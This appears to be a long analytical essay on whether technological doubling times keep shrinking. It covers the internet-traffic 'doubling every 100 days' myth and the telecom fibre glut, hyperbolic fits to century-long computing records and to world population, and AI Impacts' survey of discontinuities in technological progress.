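A doubling time of 3.7 months is 112 days, so the claim that traffic doubled about every 100 days was roughly true for two years. During that time, web browsers and flat-rate pricing helped turn the internet from a tool for academics into a consumer service.

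The figures up to 1994 are precise because the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, paid for the main backbone and measured its traffic. Private companies then took over, and most kept their figures secret. There is no estimate for 1995, and later estimates have wide ranges. The period of fast growth also includes the change from measuring traffic on one network to estimating it for all of them. If other backbones had carried as much traffic as the government's in 1994, the doubling time for the next two years would have been 4.3 months instead of 3.7.

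Growth after 1996 is easier to confirm because some academic networks published their measurements. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that traffic from the United States to SWITCH, the Swiss university network, grew by a steady 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, doubling every 13 months. SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link at the end of 1998, but traffic growth sped up only briefly. Other estimates varied. The consulting firm RHK put overall growth at about 200% a year, which means a doubling every 7.6 months. Even that is half as fast as the growth of 1995 and 1996.

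The doubling time of internet traffic therefore returned to its old value of about a year. Network engineers told Odlyzko in 2010 that a shortage of equipment caused part of the slowdown in 1997. Manufacturers could not supply routers (the machines that direct traffic) that were fast enough, and local telephone companies were slow to provide links. But growth did not speed up again when the shortage eased. By 2002 Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer then at the telecommunications company WorldCom, expected traffic to grow by as little as 40% in 2003.

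### How the 100-day figure spread

Long after 1996, people still said that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002), traced the figure to UUNET, a WorldCom subsidiary that ran one of the largest internet backbones. A 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi attributed it to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist.

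The US Department of Commerce spread the figure much more widely in April 1998 with *The Emerging Digital Economy*, by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, which included it twice, once as a UUNET estimate and once as fact. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) found that the source for the second mention was a telephone interview with someone at a market research firm. After the Commerce report appeared, the Associated Press attributed the doubling to the government. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator, repeated a similar figure for 1999 in a book. In late 2000 the head of Level 3, a company building a fibre network, told financial analysts that the country could not possibly have enough fibre for such growth.

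O'Dell was usually describing network capacity rather than traffic. In a talk at Stanford, *The future of the Internet* (O'Dell, 2000), he explained that UUNET measured its network by multiplying the speed of each link by its length, and that this number doubled about every four months. By that measure, a link twice as long counts as twice the capacity, even if it carries the same data. His figures for 1998 and 1999 are consistent with the claim, rising from about 38,000 units to just over 250,000 in a year, a doubling every 4.4 months. In November 2000 he wrote, in an email that circulated on the mailing list of NANOG, an association of network operators, that capacity had to double every four months or so for traffic to double every year. That rate of traffic growth agrees with Coffman and Odlyzko's.

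Others at UUNET did not make the distinction. Two months before that email, the company's chief operating officer told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. WorldCom officials conceded in 2002 that traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days, but denied intending to mislead.

O'Dell told the Stanford audience that UUNET had expanded its network a millionfold in six years, and he assumed that it would have to grow by another factor of one million to ten million in the next five. That would have required the doubling time to shrink from about 3.6 months to three months or less.

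### Arithmetic that nobody did

A short calculation would have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko worked out that at that rate, traffic would have doubled 24 times between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000, a 17-million-fold rise from 15 terabytes a month to about 250 million terabytes a month. Each of 500 million users would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Actual traffic on American backbones was between 7,000 and 12,500 times lower than the calculated figure.

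In 1998 JANET, the British university network, doubled the capacity of its transatlantic link. Coffman and Odlyzko looked up JANET's daily statistics and found that traffic rose by less than a third, while average use of the link fell from nearly 60% to about 35%. JANET's own announcement had seemed to confirm that users would fill any capacity they got, because it reported that afternoon usage was already above 80 of the available 90 megabits a second.

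JANET's announcement covered a few busy moments, and UUNET's number was for the capacity of its cables. Both may have been accurate, but neither measured traffic over time. The academic networks published daily or monthly totals that outsiders could add up. Those networks were small and may not have been typical, but their growth agreed with the estimates for the whole country. Coffman and Odlyzko worked for AT&T, which competed with WorldCom and so had an interest in the result. But AT&T's internet division was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. Its managers did not hear of the research until the end of 2000, and some were disappointed to learn that growth was slower.

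Experienced engineers at large networks told Odlyzko in 2010 that they had known by the late 1990s that the figure was false. Some stayed silent out of loyalty to colleagues, and others found the claim useful when they asked for bigger budgets. Managers at Genuity, another large carrier, feared that publishing lower growth would make the company look as if it was losing customers. The real figures had been public since *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put growth at about 100% a year.

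### The fibre glut

More than a dozen companies built expensive networks for the traffic they expected. Dreazen reported one estimate that by 2002 American carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre they had installed. The price of transmission capacity had fallen by an average of 65% a year over the previous two years, to about an eighth of its starting level. Global Crossing, 360networks, XO and many others went bankrupt or closed. WorldCom was also failing, after an accounting scandal involving more than $7.4 billion.

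The 2.7% figure makes the mistake look somewhat worse than it was, because digging is the expensive part of laying fibre and carriers sensibly install more than they need at first. WDM added to the surplus. At the upper estimate of 35,000 terabytes a month, total traffic on American backbones at the end of 2000 averaged about 106 gigabits a second. Carriers were then installing equipment that ran at 10 gigabits a second on each colour of light, so a single fibre with 80 colours could have carried more than seven times that average.

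According to TaoSecurity, Odlyzko estimated that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. Noam (2006), an economist at Columbia University, counted more than $1 trillion in debt across the worldwide telecommunications industry and a $4 trillion fall in its stock market value.

The 100-day figure was one of several causes of the boom and bust. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the episode makes sense only in the context of new technology and new regulation, which made demand very hard to forecast. But the figure gave investors a reason not to worry about oversupply. If traffic had really doubled every 100 days, a network with 30 times too much capacity would have been full in about 16 months. With traffic doubling every year, the same network needed almost five years to fill,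 while its owners had to pay interest on their debts.

In a later message to NANOG, Odlyzko gave his impression that carriers never used much of the fibre from around 2000 because better fibre came on the market. They did use some of the empty pipes they had laid beside it. By 2010 traffic had also caught up with the capacity of much of the equipment, and Tkach reported that transmission systems from the early 2000s were filling up.

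## Century-long records and the curves fitted to them

Disks, fibres and processors each slowed when one technology reached its limits. But a record that covers a whole task, such as storing information by the best available method, can keep improving after one method stalls, because users can switch to another. Some of these records go back more than a century, and they provide the best statistical evidence that doubling times can keep shrinking for a long time.

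### Six series of best performances

In 2006 Koh and Magee, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published data on three tasks: storing information, sending it and calculating with it. They measured each task by raw performance and by performance per dollar, at 2004 prices.

| Task | Performance measure | Technologies in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Information per unit of volume | Punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
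| Transmission | Kilobits per second | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | Millions of instructions per second | Mechanical calculators, then computers based on vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee treated all six as roughly exponential and fitted a straight line to each on a logarithmic scale.

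Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, reanalysed the same data and, like Koh and Magee, kept only record performances. If the fastest machines in four successive years managed 1, 3, 2 and 5 calculations a second, the series would be 1, 3 and 5. This suits patchy historical data because researchers need to trace only the best calculators, not every one ever sold. But a standstill adds no entries, so if progress stalls just before the data end, the series stops a little early and a curve fitted to it will not show the stall.

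An ordinary straight-line fit also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely here. The successors of a machine far above the trend tend to be above the trend too, so ten such machines are weaker evidence than ten independent records would be. Nagy and colleagues therefore allowed errors in neighbouring years to be correlated, with a correlation that weakens as the gap between two records grows.

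### A doubling time that falls in a straight line

To test for acceleration, they fitted a formula that includes exponential growth as a special case:

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α sets the level and β sets the pace. The shape parameter λ determines how the curve bends. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). Growth is slower than exponential when λ is positive and faster when λ is negative.

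The doubling time at any date is ln 2 divided by the growth rate of y, which works out as:

doubling time = ln 2 × [1 + λ(α + βt)] / β

This expression is linear in t, so the doubling time follows a straight line with a slope of 0.693λ. If λ is negative, the line eventually reaches zero. At that date the square bracket is also zero, and zero raised to a negative power is infinite.

Two invented examples show how sensitive the date is. Both start with a doubling time of eight years in 1900.

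| λ | Doubling time in 1950 | Doubling time in 2000 | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 4.5 years | 1.1 years | 2015 |
| −0.09 | 4.9 years | 1.8 years | 2028 |

In this family of curves, each doubling takes 2^λ times as long as the one before. When λ is −0.15, that factor is 0.90, so each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Kokotajlo proposed this rule for the time horizon of AI agents.

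Nagy and colleagues found a statistically significant negative λ in all six series, so their estimated doubling times shorten from 1900 to 1950 and again from 1950 to 2000. But the margins of error on the dates when the fitted curves reach infinity were far too wide for those dates to be meaningful.

Those dates also depend on the choice of formula. The curve is the solution of dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that for equations of this type, all superexponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. With other kinds of growth, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the quantity stays finite at every date. A negative λ is thus evidence that growth was accelerating, but not that it was heading for infinity at a finite date.

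*What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for information technology, separately estimates that computing performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960 and every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, which gives 10 doublings in the first period and 13 in the second. Only one hyperbola in Nagy and colleagues' family of curves matches both counts. Each of its doublings takes about 11% less time than the last, and it extrapolates badly, reaching infinity in 1994.

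### Four curves through the same points

Nagy and colleagues compared their formula with three alternatives.

| Curve | Doubling time | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | Constant | 4 |
| Two-piece exponential | Constant except for one change at a break | 6 |
| Double exponential | Shrinks by the same proportion each year | 5 |
| Hyperbola (the formula above) | Shrinks by the same amount each year | 5 |

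The double exponential comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who argues that progress in computing speeds up indefinitely. In this curve the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time approaches zero but never reaches it.

Kurzweil's derivation, in the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, starts from the assumption that the speed of computers is proportional to the world's stock of knowledge, W. New knowledge then accumulates in proportion to that speed multiplied by the resources people devote to computing, N:

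dW/dt = constant × N × W

The growth rate of W is therefore proportional to N. If N doubles every ten years, so does the growth rate, but if N stays constant, W follows an ordinary exponential. All the acceleration in this model comes from resources that grow exponentially forever, so the model has the same weakness as any trend that depends on rising budgets.

Comparing the four curves requires some penalty for complexity, since a curve with more parameters can bend to fit almost anything. Nagy and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion:

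BIC = ln(number of data points) × (number of parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The score combines the likelihood, which measures how well the curve fits, with a penalty for each parameter, and a lower score is better. With 25 data points, each extra parameter adds 3.2, so it lowers the score only if it improves the fit enough to offset that.

The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in every series except raw transmission speed. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six. These differences were all too small to rank the three curves. Only the plain exponential clearly failed, since the range of plausible values for λ excluded zero in every series and a separate test rejected it in favour of the two-piece version in all six.

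The data show that doubling times were shorter at the end of the twentieth century than at the start, but not whether they shrank steadily or dropped once, because the fitted curves almost coincide over the period of the data. The curves diverge enormously beyond that period.

Nagy and colleagues objected to the two-piece curve on theoretical grounds. A model that allows one unexplained change of pace gives no reason to rule out another, so they expected it to predict poorly. That is a fair criticism of the curve as a forecasting tool, but disks, processors and optical fibre did go through further changes of pace. A hyperbola also can't represent a later slowdown, even though growth must slow before the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

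### One break around the Second World War

The case for a single break is strongest in computing. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices, from early calculators to modern computers. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one unit, which is about the computing power of someone who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

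Machines improved on hand calculation very slowly at first. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with its adding machine. Manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculators by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920, but the machines were not getting much faster.

Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001), an earlier version of the study, estimates that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war and that computer power then grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. The doubling time fell from about 30 years to 19 months. When growth sped up, electrical relays and then vacuum tubes were replacing mechanical wheels, and both switch far faster than a wheel can turn.

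An average growth rate over the whole period hides changes in the doubling time. Nordhaus (2002), in a later draft, gives growth of 30% to 35% a year since 1900, which is a doubling every 2.3 to 2.6 years. Computing could have averaged that rate without ever growing at it for long.

The choice of dates also explains much of the apparent disagreement with *What Next?*. At Nordhaus's two rates, with a break in 1940, computing power doubled fewer than 2 times from 1890 to 1940 and almost 13 times from 1940 to 1960, an average of one doubling every 4.9 years. The seven-year figure in *What Next?* is probably also an average of a very slow period and a very fast one. Steve Jurvetson, a technology investor, warned Nagy and colleagues that people can tell almost any story by choosing where to divide a series.

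Nordhaus changed his measure of performance at about the same time as the trend changed, which is a reason for caution. For machines up to about 1944, he measured how fast they could add. For later ones, he used instructions per second, formulas that also took account of memory, and eventually benchmark programs. A change of measure can raise or lower the whole series once, like the change in NHGRI's assumed coverage, but it can't produce growth of 55% a year for six decades.

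Nagy and colleagues did not interpret the break dates in their fits as technological revolutions, since the dates were only the ones that fit best. Nordhaus's break is more convincing because the machines changed in an obvious way at the same time.

### The trends since the data ended

Koh and Magee's data came out in 2006, soon after years of unusually fast improvement in disks, fibres and processors. Fast improvement at the end of a series makes a fitted curve bend upwards.

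In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), Rieber and a co-author extended the series for computing per dollar with prices and benchmark results for newer processors. They found that computing per dollar, adjusted for inflation, was still growing exponentially. They presented this as good news for the trend, and it was compared with the other series, but it also meant that the doubling time had stopped shrinking.

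Other measures had slowed. Memory chips had long quadrupled in capacity every three years. Rieber and a co-author cite Hennessy and Patterson's finding that capacity doubled every two years from 1998 and only once from 2006 to 2010. The price of a gigabyte of disk space had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and were then fairly flat. Rieber and the co-author blame the floods, but the thermal limit on disk density was already slowing progress and better explains why the old trend did not resume.

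Figures from later years allow a similar check for all three of Koh and Magee's tasks. These figures do not continue the original series exactly, but they measure nearly the same things.

| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-disk density | 1 year (late 1990s to about 2002) | 9 years (2011–2016) |
| Capacity of one optical fibre | 2 years or less (two decades to about 2002) | 3 years (about 2002–2012) |
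| Computing power per dollar | 19 months (average, 1940–2001) | 20 months (AI chips, since 2023) |

Neither adding platters nor switching to flash memory brought storage close to its pace of improvement in 2000. Koh and Magee measured storage by volume, so extra platters count as progress, but even the capacity of a whole drive doubled only about once every five years from 2016 to 2025. Flash memory, the obvious successor to hard drives, was doubling in density every 2.4 years in the mid-2010s.

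Computing per dollar held up much better. Its doubling time shrank dramatically once and then settled. The doubling time for AI chips' price-performance in the mid-2020s is almost exactly the average for the six decades after 1940, although this measure differs from Nordhaus's because AI chips are specialised for the arithmetic that neural networks use.

Doubling times may have kept shrinking on only one measure, the raw speed of the largest machine. The speed of the largest AI training system has doubled about every 6.6 months since 2022. Koh and Magee included supercomputers, so a strict continuation of their raw-speed series might well include AI training systems. But on a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for only about a third of the growth in their speed, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest.

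### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a hyperbolic formula for world population in *Science*. It is the oldest forecast from a hyperbola, and the period it covered has now ended.

They started from the equation for exponential growth, in which a population N grows at a constant rate a:

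dN/dt = a × N

Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population gets more crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at overcoming hazards and producing what it needs. They therefore let a rise with N. If a is proportional to N, growth is proportional to N², and the solution is a hyperbola. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, they fitted it to 24 published estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1958. The result was:

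N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles each time the remaining period halves. In Nagy and colleagues' terms, λ is about −1, a far sharper acceleration than a 10% cut per doubling.

The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since the formula had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, writes that von Foerster wanted to draw attention to the need to keep the population in bounds, and did not expect it to become infinite. Von Foerster's paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the birth rate down.

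The formula closely fitted nearly two thousand years of past population, with a typical error of about 7%. It also did well for decades after publication. A 1987 paper in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* is titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around then.

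The table compares the formula with population estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | About 475 | 8.3 |

The 2026 figure is the United Nations projection for 1 July, which Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives as 8,300,678,395. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a slightly lower 8.2 billion for the same month. Even if the date of infinity were moved five and a half years later, to the limit of the margin of error, and the other numbers were unchanged, the formula would still give 31 billion people in 2026.

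Population growth began to slow decades before the population fell below the formula's values. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the growth rate peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year, only three years after the forecast, and had fallen below 1% by 2020. The formula gave a rate of just 1.6% for 1963, so the real population was growing faster than predicted. The formula's rate did not reach 2% until 1977. By then the real population was above the formula's value, and it stayed above until the 1990s.

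For about 30 years, then, anyone who checked the forecast against the population would have concluded that the hyperbola was working, although they could have seen much earlier from the growth rate that it wasn't.

In 2026 the population is growing by 0.83% a year, which would double it in 84 years. When growth peaked in 1963, the doubling time was less than 35 years. Growth has slowed to the rate the formula gives for 1907. No physical limit forced the slowdown. As Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

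### How well a hyperbola can predict its own date

Von Foerster and his colleagues trusted extrapolation partly because earlier observers could apparently have made the same forecast. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

Later data make this look too optimistic. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to population estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. Until about 1700, the population followed a gently accelerating curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Growth then became much faster, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The data from 1700 to 2000 fit a new hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. A forecaster with perfect records up to 1700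 would therefore have predicted a date about 1,100 years later than the new curve gives, because there was no sign of the change in the earlier trend.

Yakovenko also suggests looking for hyperbolic growth by plotting 1/N instead of N. A hyperbola then becomes a straight line that falls to zero on the date when N would become infinite. The reciprocal of world population follows such a line closely from about 1800 to 2000 and then bends away from it. Yakovenko replaces the line with a curve that levels out before it reaches zero, which gives a peak population of 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN's figure for 2026 is already higher than that, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank data, which run slightly lower. The Census Bureau expects population to peak at 10.6 billion in 2092.

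Even a long record leaves the date of the singularity uncertain. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. Yakovenko notes that these dates gave exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively, and considers all three consistent with a simple hyperbola given the scatter of the data. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) concludes that statistical error makes it almost impossible to estimate the date reliably. It adds that versions of these models that move forward in discrete steps, as real populations do from one generation to the next, never become infinite.

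### World output

Economists have applied the same idea to the world's economic output. In 1993 Michael Kremer found that for most of history the world's population grew faster as it got larger, which he explained by there being more people to invent things. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047.

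Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed this evidence, objected that estimates of output for ancient and medieval times are too unreliable to support such a curve. He thought the data fit a single large jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as they fit a smooth acceleration over thousands of years. Robin Hanson, an economist, had earlier described the record as three exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports that each grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

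The choice here is again between a hyperbola and a few exponential pieces, as it was for Nagy and colleagues, but the data are far worse. The modern figures are better and don't show continued acceleration. In Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, world output grew by 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by about 3% a year over the next 25 years, so its doubling time lengthened from about 14 years to 23.

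## Surveys of many technologies at once

Genome sequencing, disks and the other cases so far are individual histories, chosen because someone found them interesting. Estimating how often technologies accelerate, and how long the faster growth lasts, requires a large collection of trends. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, assembled one by looking for sudden advances in the history of technology. Researchers at Oxford, MIT and the Santa Fe Institute assembled others to test forecasts of industrial costs.

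### Thirty-eight trends and their jumps

AI Impacts wanted to know whether AI might advance abruptly, so it looked for abrupt progress elsewhere. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden steps. They collected about ninety suggestions and studied 38 trends, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later proposed the 10% rule for time horizons, was one of the main authors.

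They measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly gain − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which counts as a 95-year jump. The investigation reports jumps of more than ten years in 20 of the 38 trends. Ten events caused jumps of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. One was the atomic bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per unit of weight.

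In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) also counted changes in the rate of progress, because a trend can jump without growing any faster afterwards. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of rate. Such a change coincided with a jump in 14 of the 20 trends that had jumps, while at most one of the 18 trends without jumps had one. Grace took this as a sign that further fast progress may follow a jump, but called it "a quick observation" that needed checking.

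Part of the link comes from how AI Impacts measured jumps. If a measure that gained 2 units a year starts gaining 30, the first yearly reading after the change shows 15 years of progress at the old rate. This counts as a 14-year jump, even though only the growth rate has changed. The researchers switched to the new rate only after two surprising readings in a row, so a large enough acceleration would nearly always register as a jump too.

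### After the rate changed

The count of 15 does not show how long the faster progress lasted, but AI Impacts' pages on individual technologies give enough detail to follow several of them further.

| Measure | Before | Fast period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in western Europe | Doubled every 104 years | Doubled every 43 years | Data end in 1800 |
| Brightest artificial light | Doubled about every 170 years | Doubled every 4 to 6 months, 1960–1976 | No progress for 19 years, then growth again |
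| Airspeed record | Rose 16 mph a year | Rose 129 mph a year, 1955–1965 | Last record in 1976 |
| Highest superconducting temperature | Rose 0.41 kelvin a year | Rose from 35 to about 125 kelvin, 1986–1988 | Little progress until about 2015 |
| Land speed record | Rose 1.8 mph a year | Rose 164 mph a year, 1964–1965 | No progress from 1970 to 1997 |

AI Impacts treated the last three as linear trends, so the table gives yearly gains instead of doubling times.

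Book production is the clearest case of a doubling time that settled at a shorter value. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020) attributes the change to the printing press. Before the press, the numbers of monasteries, universities and towns explained much of the variation in output. Afterwards, cheaper books attracted more readers, and larger sales lowered prices further. Output grew fastest at first, doubling about every 23 years between 1500 and 1550, so the average doubling time of 43 years includes slower growth later. The figures from before printing are weak because historians had to correct a small surviving sample of manuscripts for several kinds of bias.

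Light intensity accelerated the most dramatically, but its history is more complicated. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* (2020) reports one large jump, in 1943, when Manhattan Project scientists surrounded explosives with argon gas to produce very bright flashes for photography. That method hardly improved over the next 60 years. The fast growth came from lasers, which arrived in 1960 without causing a jump and then doubled in intensity about every four months for 15 years. A later AI Impacts page gives a rise of ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, which implies a doubling time closer to six months. Progress stopped in 1976 and resumed in the mid-1990s. Intensity doubled once a year on average over the five decades after the first laser, so this case also counts as settled if the average includes the standstill.

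For aircraft, the fast period began in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research plane, raised the record by 310 mph. Even without that jump, records rose by about 100 mph a year until 1965. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) lists no records after 1976. On land, AI Impacts (2019) attributes the faster rate to jet-propelled cars and measured it over little more than a year. Both records eventually improved more slowly than they had before their fast periods.

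Progress in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, also sped up only briefly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) reports that physicists had expected a ceiling of about 30 kelvin until a new class of ceramics broke it in 1986. The new average rate it gives, 5.7 kelvin a year, is a misleading guide to later progress because most of the gain came in the first two years. The record passed 130 kelvin in 1993 and then stayed nearly flat for two decades.

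The height of the tallest structure is the oldest example, and it had the longest pause in growth. According to Grace, the record took about seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Egyptian builders then reached 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Such pauses are common in the 11 series covered by AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), in which Jeffrey Heninger identified 23 periods of progress and 18 plateaus by eye. The periods of progress lasted 20 years on average and the plateaus 21, but both ranged from five years to more than fifty. Heninger was collecting examples of progress that stopped, so these series probably spent a larger share of their time on plateaus than technology in general does.

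### Warships and the Great Eastern

One trend in the study accelerated for more than two centuries. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) tracks the largest British ships of the line, warships that fought in long rows, firing at an opposing row. Navies had good reason to build bigger ships because they carried more guns and were harder to sink. The sizes below are in tons of "builder's old measurement", an estimate of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width.

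| Period | Size at the start | Size at the end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1637–1804 | 1,522 | 2,530 | 228 years |
| 1804–1839 | 2,530 | 3,104 | 119 years |
| 1839–1855 | 3,104 | 3,853 | 51 years |
| 1855–1863 | 3,853 | 6,643 | 10 years |
| 1863–1876 | 6,643 | 8,946 | 30 years |

A hyperbola fits the first four rows well:

tonnage = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, and the formula gives an infinite tonnage in about 1869. Tonnage doubles each time the period left before that date shrinks to an eighth. A curve of this shape starting at 1,522 tons in 1637 reaches twice that size in 1840. HMS Queen, of 1839, measured 3,104 tons. The curve doubles again by 1865, and HMS Warrior was already about that size in 1860. The next doubling, to roughly 12,200 tons, should have come in 1868, but the largest ship in the data was still 8,946 tons in 1876.

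Builder's measurement became less reliable after 1860, and growth slowed even more when measured by the ships' weight. The doubling time for weight rose from 10 years between 1855 and 1863 to 85 years between 1863 and 1876.

AI Impacts did not know why the trend was hyperbolic. Its researchers chose the formula to fit the data, so the close fit is less impressive than a successful forecast would have been. The switch from wooden to iron hulls explains the last burst of growth. Wooden hulls had reached their limit by the late 1850s, when the seams of two very long British frigates opened under the strain. Warrior, which had an iron hull, was 43% larger than any earlier ship in the series.

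The civilian steamship Great Eastern, from 1858, was 22,990 tons, about six times the size of the largest warship of 1855. An exponential trend based on the warships would not have reached that size for another 416 years. The ship was only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, which was the most any ship could have been at that date, because the curve reached infinity 11 years later. Someone who believed in the hyperbola could therefore have taken the ship as confirmation.

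Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to make the journey. The ship lost money for years on the Atlantic, and its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable. No ship was longer until 1899, none had a higher gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) until 1901, and none could carry more passengers until 1913.

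Other passenger ships kept growing during those forty years. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists liners of 3,270 gross tons in 1845, 10,499 in 1889 and 31,938 in 1907. Their tonnage doubled every 26 years from 1845 to 1889 and every 11 years from 1889 to 1907. A series with only record holders, like the century-long computing data, would instead show no growth for 43 years, because one ship had been built far ahead of demand.

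### Forecasts tested on past costs

Testing old forecasts is another way to find out how steady trends are. In 2013 Bela Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Quan Bui and Jessika Trancik compared several forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, solar cells and computers. They used hindcasting, which MIT News describes as applying each formula to past data and checking it against what happened. The two best were a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which they fall by a constant percentage for each percentage increase in cumulative production.

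Errors grew quickly as forecasts looked further ahead. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the paper's finding that the square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly with the length of the forecast, so a forecast twice as far ahead had roughly four times the logarithmic error.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, then treated progress as a random walk with drift:

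log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + n

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock whose typical size is K. Shocks accumulate in this model, so after an unexpected price cut, the forecast starts from the lower price and continues at the usual rate. It does not return to the old trend line.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest cost and extended the average rate of the last m years. If K is known, the average squared error of the forecast, in natural logarithms, is:

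K² × (τ + τ² / m)

The first term comes from unpredictable future shocks. The second comes from mistakes in estimating the drift, and it grows much faster as forecasts reach further ahead. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket equals 30 with five years of data and 15 with twenty.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the model predicted, once they allowed for the fact that shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. They had thought it quite likely that errors would grow faster, as they would if technologies often switched to a new rate of improvement and stayed there. They concluded that such breaks do occur, but are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast".

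### A recent fast rate or the long average

Under the error formula, longer averages give smaller forecast errors, but only if the drift has stayed the same. Suppose a cost falls by 0.2 a year on the natural logarithmic scale for 15 years, which halves it every 3.5 years, and then by 0.4 a year for five years, which halves it every 1.7 years. With K at 0.2, the typical errors in a ten-year forecast are as follows, with a constant-drift case for comparison.

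| What the underlying rate does | Error using the last 5 years | Error using all 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant throughout | 3.0-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Doubles for the last 5 years and stays there | 3.0-fold | 5.4-fold |
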